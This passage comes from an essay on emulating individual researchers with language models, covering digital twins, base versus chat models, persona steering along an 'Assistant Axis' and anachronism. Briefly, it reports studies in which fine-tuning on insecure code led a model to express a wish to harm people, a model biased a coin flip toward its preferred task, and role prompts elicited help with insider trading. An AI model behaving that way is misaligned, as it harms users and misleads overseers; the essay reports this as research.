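The models have less to do than an emulated researcher would, because the background passage is the author's own account of the problem, written after the work was finished. The author has already chosen and framed the problem, and for many users that choice is the part of research judgment they most want from an emulation. The passage also gives the models information about the author even in the no-history condition. This is like asking Roe's emulation about deception detection after showing it the opening paragraph of her paper on the subject. Her earlier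 papers would then have less to add, which might be one reason that including earlier papers added nothing here.

The prompt does not ask the model to imitate anyone. It tells the model that it is a brilliant researcher and offers the two earlier papers as inspiration, without explaining that they come from the person whose next step it should predict. Anyone building an emulation would explain this and supply more than two papers. The weak results therefore apply most directly to models that are given a little of someone's work and no instruction to imitate that person. The longer prompting procedure is closer to a real emulation, but it was tested only on the two small models.

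Models may also have memorized the test papers, which could distort the comparison. GPT-5.1 and similar models were very probably trained on Rosenthal and Nakov's paper and many of the others. A model that had memorized a test paper would score higher without the author's earlier work, which would leave less room for that work to improve the score. GPT-5.1's proposal about tweets shows no sign of this, but other cases may differ. Only tests on papers written after a model's training ended would settle the question, and researchers have so far used such papers mostly to test whether a model can predict developments in a field.

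Nobody appears to have published a replication, or to have run the benchmark on the stronger models of 2026. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) did include some newer models, but it tested writing style. Six models imitated the reviews of particular authors, and they came closer when an author's six sample reviews resembled one another. The rank correlation between the similarity of the samples and the closeness of the imitation was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 for Claude Opus, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Ways of thinking may follow the same pattern, with some researchers much easier to emulate than others, and an average over 100 researchers would hide those differences.

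### Learning a person's taste from ratings

Another way to learn how someone thinks about new ideas is to have them rate many of them. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD students each rate 2,000 machine-written research ideas, five for each of 400 requests from real users. The requests covered fields from machine learning to economics and the humanities. Gu, Lin and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict each student's ratings and tested it on 80 requests it had not seen.

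Given two ideas that a student had rated differently, the model trained on that student's ratings ordered them correctly 76.6% of the time for one student and 80.0% for the other. The model trained on the other student's ratings was correct 74.7% and 74.6% of the time. So most of what the models learned was common to both students, and training on a student's own ratings added only about 2 points for the first student and 5 for the second. Neither student rated the ideas again later, so it is hard to know how much more the models could have learned.

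Gu and colleagues used these predictions to train a small model to write ideas for each student. The students then chose blind between its ideas and those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One student preferred the tailored model's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would give 19 or more about one time in ten, and 17 or more about three times in ten. A better test of personal taste would have each student choose between their own tailored model and the other student's. Gu and colleagues ran that comparison only with language models as raters, and each rater preferred the model tailored to it.

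Their results are also a reason to be careful about using GPT-5-nano as a judge. A model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Gemini 3.7 Flash's ratings 91% of the time, but it ordered the students' pairs correctly 54% and 46% of the time, about what guessing would get. A language model's sense of a good idea can evidently be far from a particular researcher's, though rating how much one likes an idea is a different task from judging whether two proposals match.

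Roe could rate several hundred ideas about deception detection without spending a year on the subject. The ratings would give her emulation some evidence of her taste there, but the topic would then no longer be entirely outside her record. Gu and colleagues did not test whether ratings carry over to a new subject, because they split their data by request and the same fields could appear in both parts. Their results bear on how an emulation might learn from ratings in a field the person has already covered.

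## What fills the gap when data about the person run out?

Roe's emulation has to give some answer to the question about deception detection. With little evidence about Roe herself, the best guess is that she thinks what most people in her field think, so a good predictor's answer should move toward the consensus.

Insurers face the same problem when they set a premium. They know the average cost of customers in the same class, and they have a few years of one customer's own claims, which may reflect luck. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains the standard solution, which is to start from the class average and give the customer's own claims more weight as they accumulate. For a researcher, the formula becomes:

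estimate = field mean + n/(n + k) × (the person's observed deviation from the field mean)

Here n is the number of relevant items in the record, and k is the variance of the noise in one item divided by the variance between researchers. This estimate has the smallest expected squared error of any that is a straight-line function of the person's own average.

Suppose researchers rate projects out of 10. For one kind of project, the field's average rating is 6 and Roe's is 4. Each of her ratings varies with her mood and the details of the proposal. The variance from this noise is four times the variance from real differences between researchers, so k = 4.

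| Relevant items in the record | Weight on Roe's own ratings | Estimated distance from the field | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The formula assumes that every item bears equally on the question, which stops being true when the topic changes. Suppose all 36 of Roe's ratings are for projects on reward hacking, and researchers' leanings on reward hacking correlate at 0.3 with their leanings on deception detection. The estimate for deception detection is then only 0.54 points from the field (0.3 × 1.8). One or two ratings on deception detection itself would have moved it about as far. Even thousands more ratings on reward hacking would raise that distance to at most 0.6.

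As a question moves away from the researcher's record, there is less relevant data about them, so the emulation becomes conventional on the questions where people wanted an unusual mind. Shrinking every estimate toward the field's average reduces the total error across the field, but it misrepresents the most unusual researchers the most.

### Why varied answers don't bring the person back

A user might try to get around this by running the emulation many times. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and if the record doesn't show Roe's view, those probabilities will roughly follow the spread of opinion among people who could have written her papers. Suppose 60% of them would decline the two-year project and 40% would accept it. Taking the most likely reply gives a refusal every time, while sampling gives about six refusals and four acceptances in ten runs. The sampled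 replies reflect the views of different people who could have written the papers, and the user can't tell which view is Roe's.

Sampling also makes the predictions less accurate. Always declining would match 60% of these people, while sampling would match 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²).

Fine-tuning can restore spread, but with the same weakness. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that Ahn and colleagues re-scored came close to the human spread but predicted individual differences less well. The typical gap between its average answer and the human average also grew, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

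### Digital twins and the people they copy

A digital twin is a simulated version of a real person, usually built from survey answers. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected data for building twins by questioning each participant for about 2.4 hours over four waves. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies had 164 preregistered outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and took the same studies as that person.

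The new studies covered many subjects that the earlier questions had not, so this is a fairly close test of what happens when data about a person run out. But the participants were members of the public answering surveys, and research judgment may be easier or harder to predict than survey answers.

For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the people's. This shows whether the model can predict who will answer higher than whom. They also measured accuracy, meaning how close each twin's answer was to its own person's on the response scale.

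| What the model knew about the person | Average correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.080 | 0.734 |
| Demographics only | 0.145 | 0.746 |
| All earlier answers | 0.197 | 0.748 |

A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The first row is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. The twins did learn something from the records, since a conventional statistical model needed about 180 participants' answers to the same question to match their correlation. Accuracy barely changed, and random answers already scored 0.629.

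The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by an average of 0.175 from those of the model given no information about the person, and by 0.252 from the person's own. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins' answers are shrunk too far toward the model's default.

I think this is only partly right, because good predictions should vary less than the answers they predict. If a predictor used its evidence ideally, the ratio of the two spreads would equal the correlation, so the twins should have varied about a fifth as much as people. Ahn and colleagues put the ratio at 0.63 in data from the same studies. The twins therefore varied too little to represent a real population, but about three times as much as the model's knowledge of each person justified. Many of their departures from the average were mistakes, which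 helps explain why predicting the average answer for everyone beat the language model in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined.

The default was also inaccurate, with the twins' average differing significantly from the people's in 105 of the 164 outcomes. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found something similar in a survey of trust in health care. The twins' answers clustered near the centre, and on two questions they expressed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust than real respondents. When an emulation has no data about a person, it falls back on the model's estimate of the consensus, which can be wrong.

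Ahn and colleagues also found signs that personal data help less on questions further from what the data cover. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for policies, the twins captured question-specific differences that accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people. On 29 other questions, the figure was 0.4%, although people's stable question-specific differences were nearly as large there. The twins' data include party and ideology, which presumably help with policy questions. In another dataset, a model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments explained 7.57% of the variation between people in those experiments, but only 0.73% in 40 experiments left out of its training. An untuned model explained 1.77% in the same 40.

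### The default for research ideas

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, directly examined what language models default to when proposing research ideas. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to each one. They then gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of the earlier works and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also classified every idea, including its own, by motivation and method.

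Connecting separate literatures or methods was the motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the central method in 5.1% of the human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. The prompt probably explains some of the difference, because it told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given. The human ideas also came from finished papers, whose authors had months to improve on their first thoughts. Post-training may also contribute.

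The ideas often looked fine individually. GPT-5.4-mini rated how precisely each one identified a bottleneck, from 0 to 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas averaged 2.60, compared with 2.56 for the human papers. A user who saw only one answer from Roe's emulation would therefore be unlikely to notice the problem. The emulation might propose combining her reward-hacking tests with existing deception detectors, which is reasonable but also the kind of project a model proposes for almost anyone.

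None of those models was imitating a particular researcher. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* by asking for ideas suited to individuals. In a pilot, they gave Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one future direction for each. Two pairs of researchers got near-duplicate ideas, and all four ideas were about measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis, a heavily cited theme.

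A further test used fuller profiles of 95 researchers and added a penalty for any idea that resembled one already chosen for somebody else. The average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.704 with thin profiles to 0.663 with fuller profiles, and to 0.608 with the penalty added. The penalty left the score for fit between idea and researcher almost unchanged. A language model scored the fit by judging whether a researcher could carry out a project, understand it and grow from it, not whether they would have chosen it.

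### Is a person cheap to learn?

Gwern, an essayist who has founded a startup to build personalised models, is much more optimistic. He argues in *Guardian Angels* that differences between people are low-dimensional, meaning a fairly short list of numbers describes most of them. Personality and moral values might take only kilobits to specify, where a kilobit is the information in a thousand unpredictable yes-or-no answers. If so, an emulation wouldn't need millions of words from Roe as long as someone asked her the right questions.

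Suppose Roe prefers a simple method until a complicated one beats it by some margin, and all we know is that the margin lies between 0 and 64 points. Asking whether 32 points would be enough halves the range, and six questions chosen this way narrow it to a single point. Six questions about random margins would leave a range of about 16 points on average. Real answers are noisy, so the gain would be smaller in practice. To find good questions, Gwern suggests training several versions of the model and asking about whatever they disagree on. He also has a model draft many questions, write several possible answers to each, and ask the most interesting one.

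This raises n in the formula where n is lowest. It differs from having Roe rate hundreds of ideas about deception detection, because a margin learned from questions on one topic might apply to all of them.

The twins offer some support for this view. Peng and colleagues replaced each person's full record, about 128,000 characters, with a 13,000-character summary, and the twins did about as well. That could mean a short summary is enough to capture a person, or that the model used very little of the record in either form.

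Ahn and colleagues' figures count against Gwern's proposal, though less than they may appear to. They found that question-specific differences far outweigh general tendencies, but a dozen traits that each matter for different questions would produce the same pattern. Stronger evidence against it comes from a simple regression that they trained on the Twin-2K-500 records together with other participants' answers to each question. The regression explained about 15% of the variation between people, when about 61% was stable enough to predict. So more than 500 answers, many of them from the standard personality tests that Gwern wants to use, captured about a quarter of the predictable variation. The language model captured about a tenth. But everyone answered a largely fixed questionnaire, and nobody chose the next question based on what was still uncertain about that person.

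Gwern writes that current chatbots are bad at imitating him even though he has published so much. He blames this mostly on how companies train and run the models. I also hesitate to extend his claim from personality to research judgment. Roe's suspicion of deception detectors might come from one experiment that misled her for six months, and a short list of her traits would not include that experiment.

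### Agreement or regression?

Roe shares most of her field's views, so the consensus will match hers on many questions. If she agrees with her colleagues about deception detection, the emulation loses nothing by falling back on their views. But an emulation with plenty of data about her and one with none would give the same answer there, so a correct answer doesn't show how well the emulation models her.

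A tester can distinguish an emulation that has learned Roe's own views from one that fills the gaps with her field's views by scoring only the questions on which she is known to differ from her field. Suppose a tester has 100 yes-or-no questions, and Roe agrees with the majority of her field on 70 of them. Two emulations each match her on 72. The first matches her on all 70 of the shared views and on 2 of the 30 where she dissents. The second matches her on 56 of the shared views and 16 of the dissents. Although their overall scores are the same, the first has learned almost nothing about how Roe differs from her field.

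The other 70 questions are still useful for checking how often an emulation dissents when Roe does not, since one that contradicted the field on everything would match all 30 of her dissents. The second emulation dissents on 53% of the questions where Roe does and on 20% of those where she doesn't, which suggests that it contains some information about her.

The tester should also pick out Roe's dissents from one set of her answers and score the emulation against a second set. Some apparent dissents are lapses she would not repeat, and the emulation should not lose points for failing to reproduce them.

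When answers lie on a scale, testers can measure the pull toward the middle. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) fits a line relating each twin's error to the person's own answer. An emulation that always gave the field average would have a slope of −1, because its error would grow by one point for each point a person's answer was from that average. A slope of 0 would mean no pull, but noise in people's answers makes that unattainable. With answers as noisy as those in Twin-2K-500, even an emulation that matched everyone's stable leaning exactly would have a slope of about −0.4.

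## Do base models imitate a person better than chat assistants do?

An emulation's tendency toward average answers may come partly from the assistant persona. Base models have no default persona, and some researchers argue that simulations of people should start from a base model. Whether Roe's emulation would benefit depends on how much of the base model's range remains after post-training and how much research skill the base model has without that training.

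### One character colours the others

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also wrote that the United States had 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might have. In another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code produced text expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the fact that someone who slips flaws into code is more likely than most to be malicious. The wider change did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, since writing bad code on request is weak evidence about a person's character.

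By the same logic, training a model on helpful, balanced replies changes its estimate of who is speaking. That change can also affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. Heads meant the model's next task would be a probability problem, and tails meant it would be a script for poisoning a city's water supply.

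Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, with different tasks and the sides of the coin swapped, it gave more probability to whichever side led to the task the Assistant prefers. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

If the Assistant's preferences can bias a coin flip, they might also bias the choice of projects in an emulation of Roe. She builds small models that cheat on demand, and an assistant trained to avoid harmful requests might steer her emulation toward work that sounds safer. But the coin test used the tasks that Claude likes most and least, so the effect may be much weaker for choices between ordinary research projects.

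Much of the base model also seems to remain after chat training. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using chat formatting, the model treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and continued with the file's metadata, as a base model might. Users who can write prompts outside the chat format may therefore recover some of the base model's range, though chat products normally add the format automatically.

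### The Assistant Axis

A model represents each piece of text it reads or writes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that some character traits correspond to directions in the space of these lists. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, for the direction that corresponds to being the assistant.

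Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 help draw up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle, hermit and consultant, with five instructions for eliciting each. They also used 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. Each model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that did not express the role, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the line along which the roles differed most.

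Bards, ghosts and hermits were at one end of that line, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles. This axis points in roughly the same direction as the line.

The axis already exists in base models. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical main directions when they fed the same answers through Gemma's base version. They also pushed the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to start from a helpful kind of person that the base model could already produce and add features such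 as being an AI.

Pushing a tuned model slightly away from the assistant persona made it more likely to fully adopt a role. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it ordinarily replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. With the push, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often led to mystical or theatrical prose.

For this test, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, including researcher, lawyer and debugger, because models usually took on such jobs while still identifying as an AI. Roe's emulation probably has the same problem. A model can play a competent researcher without moving far from its default, so a user may not notice when it stops imitating Roe specifically. Pushing it away from the assistant would not necessarily help, because the economist from São Paulo was a more committed character but did not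 match any specific real person.

Lu and colleagues then measured how far models move along the axis during conversations. In each of four domains, another AI model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from that range. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three AI models played the user.

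The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on itself and requests for a particular authorial voice moved models away from the assistant. Technical questions and requests for checklists or editing kept them close to it.

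This is awkward for an emulated researcher, because most of what a user asks Roe will be technical. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the opening message told Qwen to be a broker who helps people trade on inside information. Qwen went along with it at first. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. That was welcome in the broker's case, but an emulation of Roe might return to the assistant in the same way after a string of questions about experimental design. Since none of those questions would be harmful, there would be no refusal to alert the user.

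### Why capping pulls the wrong way

To keep models from drifting, Lu and colleagues set a floor on how assistant-like the activations can be, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along v, and τ is the floor. For example, if v has length 1, τ is 5, and h extends 3 units along v, the formula adds 2 units of v to bring h up to the floor. It leaves h unchanged if h already extends 7 units.

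They set the floor at the 25th percentile of their recorded values, roughly the value for an average assistant reply, and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character then produced nearly 60% fewer harmful responses. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall.

But the assistant is the wrong target for an emulation. With capping, Qwen still accepted the broker's role but suggested legal alternatives or refused. With the same capping, Roe's emulation might keep her name and manner but give the assistant's opinions.

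A developer could try to compute an axis for Roe and constrain the model to it. This would require answers known to be faithful to her, and none exist for problems she never worked on. Lu and colleagues also think that a single straight direction probably misses part of a persona, and they did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length.

### What chat assistants lose

Gwern thinks post-training severely damages a model's ability to imitate a person. In *Guardian Angels* he writes that GPT-3 (2020) seemingly understood "Gwern" better than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026. By his account, the newer model is about a hundred times bigger and has access to millions more tokens of his writing. He blames post-training for tuning models to shared preferences and ignoring how much people differ. This contributes to mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few typical responses.

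He also claims that putting 100,000 tokens of his writing into the prompt does not make a chatbot write like him. He thinks examples in a prompt mostly help a model find something it learned in training, so they cannot make up for what it did not learn.

Gwern knows the original better than any other judge could. But this is one writer's judgment of imitations of himself, and he hedges it with "seemingly". His startup also rests on the premise that chatbots are bad at such imitation. GPT-3 and GPT-5.5 Pro differ in far more than post-training. He says that OpenAI deliberately blocks its chatbots from imitating named writers, which would make GPT-5.5 Pro look worse no matter how much it had learned about him.

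The newest assistants have trouble imitating ordinary writers. Most of the six models in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* failed to match the styles of the 100 Amazon reviewers they imitated. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied sentences from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. Most models' reviews were recognisably different from the human ones, and each model favoured its own words and phrases. The experiment included no base models, so it doesn't show whether they have the same trouble.

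Style may also be easier to copy in some kinds of writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) describes a test in which a model gets a few samples of a person's writing and a summary of another piece by that person, and has to write the piece. According to the review of earlier work in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, the models struggled most with forums and blogs and did better with news articles and emails. Roe's papers follow a fixed structure, so an assistant may copy them fairly well, but her blunt forum remarks could be harder to copy and could reveal more about her judgment.

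Comparing a base model with its own tuned version isolates the effect of post-training much better than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-5.5 Pro. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, using seven pairs of models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model wrote the human side of real conversations, including Reddit threads and people's chats with AI systems.

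Kang and colleagues scored the results with MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 on which 1 means that two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on all three collections they report, and the tuned models scored substantially lower. The tuned models' replies to the same context were also more alike than the base models' replies.

Tuned models are also worse at predicting what people write. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among for each next piece of text. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports that tuning typically raises perplexity on Reddit text by 50% to 100%.

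In a travel-planning example from Kang and colleagues, the simulated person had a private list of preferences, including outdoor seating and precautions against COVID. The other speaker opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model both said they were fine, but the tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of their assigned preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

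An assistant told that Roe distrusts large benchmarks may bring this up in every answer, although the real Roe could go through a whole meeting without mentioning it. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, because Kang and colleagues gave the tuned models only a brief instruction to continue as the user.

Base models also differ from one another. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the style of machine and human texts, and the base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did very well on a dimension of style where most other models failed. One proposed reason is that its training data contained no text written by earlier language models. If so, newer base models may have picked up some of chatbots' style from their training data.

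### Speaking as a person and predicting one

The evidence changes when a model predicts people's answers instead of speaking as them. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using three pairs of models and 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. In one condition, each model repeatedly answered in its own words as a survey participant, sometimes with a description such as Republican or very liberal. A language model then sorted the answers into the survey's four options. In the other condition, each model saw the options and estimated the share of people who would choose each one.

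The table shows the average error, meaning the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's distribution to match the real one.

| Model | Speaking as participants | Predicting the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
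| Olmo-3-32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tuned | not tested | 0.142 |

The base models were clearly better at speaking as participants, but on this measure they hardly beat a model that split its answers evenly across the four options, which would have scored 0.271. The tuned models did much worse. The base models did better on a second measure, which gives credit for choosing an option near the right one, and beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

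The gaps between groups were also about twice as large in tuned models' answers as in reality, whereas base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. This looks like the travel-planning result, with the tuned model exaggerating the description it was given.

The survey results suggest that an assistant may predict Roe's decision better if asked for the probability that she would decline the project than if told to be Roe and decide, because making a prediction doesn't require it to take on her character. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested groups, not individuals, so this still needs to be checked, but the comparison would be easy to run on questions Roe has already answered.

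*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence for tuned models. It tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human choices and opinions. Each model's score measures how much of the gap between an even split and people's real answers it closed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80 out of 100, and the best base model scored 15.90. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.61, compared with 13.34 for its base version. Tuned models generally did better than their base versions above about 10 billion parameters, but some smaller base models did better than their tuned versions.

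However, Hu and colleagues read base models' answers from the probabilities the models gave to each answer letter, but asked tuned models to state percentages. They had checked that this suited tuned models much better. So SimBench measures how well tuned models predict people, which is also what tuned models did best in Grief-Albert and colleagues' experiment.

Tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were divided. Roe's emulation would be most useful on questions that divide researchers.

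### The difficulty of using a base model

A base model is hard to question because it continues text. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. It may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists. To get Roe's opinion, a user has to write the beginning of a document in which her opinion would come next.

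The choice of document then affects the answer. A blog post titled "Why I'm not working on deception detection" already states the conclusion, and an interview with an enthusiastic questioner may influence the answer in a less obvious way.

A base model may also recognise a person without being able to imitate them well. The same article describes a test in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given 143 words from a new piece by Timothy B. Lee, a journalist at Understanding AI. The model identified Lee as the author, although the piece was newer than the model. It imitated him poorly when asked to continue the piece, perhaps because its training data contained too little of his writing. This is one informal trial, but most researchers have probably published less than a working journalist, so Roe's emulation could have the same problem.

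Base models may also lack research skill. Chen and colleagues' research agents used a post-trained model, whereas a base model has not been trained to use tools or work toward a goal. Marks and colleagues describe a common view among developers that post-training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. For instance, a base model has seen both good and bad code, and writes whichever is more probable in context. If post-training only drew out existing abilities, the right document might be enough to get a base model to do good research.

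The cited evidence is mixed on whether post-training can add new abilities. In one experiment, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their original training data. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. The more research ability post-training adds, the more of it an emulation loses by using a base model.

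Grief-Albert and colleagues note that the base versions of frontier models are not publicly available, so nobody outside the companies can check whether base models' advantage in speaking as people persists at that scale. For now, anyone building an emulated researcher has to choose between a strong assistant and a much weaker base model.

### Between a base model and an assistant

Fine-tuning a base model on Roe's writing would avoid the assistant persona. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* cites earlier work in which training a separate model for each author was effective for personalised writing. That is evidence about imitating text, but the Harbin team's per-person fine-tuning barely captured ways of thinking. A base model fine-tuned on twenty papers would still be hard to instruct, and would mostly have learned to write papers.

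Fine-tuning an assistant keeps its ability to follow instructions and probably most of its research skill, but may leave the assistant's preferences in place. If the persona selection model is right, training an assistant on Roe's sceptical papers could also produce a typical sceptic instead of an imitation of Roe, one that rejects deception detection because sceptics usually reject things. The language model trained on archaic bird names similarly generalized from a narrow habit to a whole period.

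Developers can also train a model's character directly, using statements about who it is supposed to be. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

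A developer could similarly train a model on statements about Roe's habits, including habits her papers never state. But someone would first have to describe her accurately, and knowing when Roe would abandon a method is much harder than answering in German.

Sharan Maiya, the lead author of an open-source version of character training, told Understanding AI that "every piece of fine-tuning is character training." He said that even training on mathematics probably produces the persona of someone who is good at mathematics, along with other qualities such a person tends to have. So a developer who made a good emulation of Roe and then trained it to run experiments might also change its persona.

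Kang and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of model in what they call a tandem model. The base model writes several candidate replies, and an assistant chooses one but can't rewrite it. The base model provides a humanlike range of replies, and the assistant screens out those that wander off the subject, as base models' replies sometimes do. The tandem scored almost the same as the base models on MAUVE. It also came closest to people in the order of moves in a conversation, such as stating a need after a request. Over three successive moves, its divergence from the human pattern was 0.280, compared with 0.325 to 0.331 for the larger base models and 0.321 to 0.389 for the tuned ones.

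A tandem emulation of Roe could use a base model to draft twenty answers about deception detection and an assistant to reject any that contradicted her papers. An assistant can usually tell which reply fits in ordinary conversation, but several of these answers might agree with everything Roe has written and still recommend different things. To choose among them, the assistant would have to rely on its own preferences or on what most researchers think.

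## What if the emulation knows things the person never knew?

Base models and chat assistants are both trained on far more text than Roe has read, and the extra knowledge can get into her emulation's answers in three ways.

Anachronism is knowledge from after the person's time. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) gives the example of beri-beri, a nutritional deficiency that people in the early twentieth century often explained as a fungal disease. An emulation of a doctor who believed this should look for a fungus, but a modern model may have him plan a trial of different diets.

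Outside expertise is knowledge from fields the person never learned. Roe has never studied psychology, but her emulation might analyse a deception detector with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. That might improve the plan, but Roe herself would have printed and read fifty of the detector's mistakes.

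An emulation can be influenced by the person's reputation, meaning what other people have said about them. Suppose Roe's critics call her the woman who hates benchmarks. If the model was trained on the critics' writing as well as her papers, her emulation may reject a small, careful benchmark that the real Roe would have liked. This influence is hard to notice because the answer sounds so much like her.

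### Characters who should know less

Emulating children is a simple way to test whether a model uses knowledge the person lacks. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports that real pupils answered 68.7% of a test's questions correctly, while six language models told to act as fifth-graders scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

Kang and colleagues say that base models make some typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people do. They are exploring a supervisor model that would estimate how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact, and let the base model use the fact with that probability. The supervisor could start from the reference lists in Roe's papers, but she knows many things she has never cited.

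Novels are convenient for testing anachronism because every event has a known place in the story. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) placed 14 characters from four series at particular moments and generated 10,895 interview questions. Harry Potter in his first year at school, for example, should not be able to name his wife. Each model was told to ignore anything later than the character's moment and tested on a sample of 600 questions. GPT-4o avoided revealing the future on only 46% of questions about later events, but scored 90% on questions about events the character had witnessed.

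A separate step raised the 46% to 94.5%. The same model first identified the book and chapter a question referred to, and the software added a warning not to answer if the event lay in the character's future. This method depends on events having chapter numbers. A model could date a named paper in the same way, but it couldn't look up a date for a hunch about deception detection that draws on a hundred papers.

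*TimeChara* also found that searching the books for relevant passages made GPT-4 Turbo worse on questions about the future, because the search returned later chapters. Its score fell from 46.5% to 33.5%, but was 50% when the search covered only earlier events. Anyone emulating Roe as she was in 2020 should filter her record by date too.

Models playing real people also answer questions those people could not have answered. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, asked four models to play 100 historical figures and name American presidents who took office after the figures had died. Llama 3.1 8B declined 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while the other two almost always answered. One model playing Marie Curie first claimed not to know the 46th president, then asked her husband and reported that it was Joe Biden. The prompts did not tell the models to respect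 the date of death, so these rates show what the models do by default.

Many models can identify what a character wouldn't know but still answer questions about it. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a character would know a modern concept or a person from another world. Then, in separate runs, they asked factual questions about the same things, with declining to answer as one of five options.

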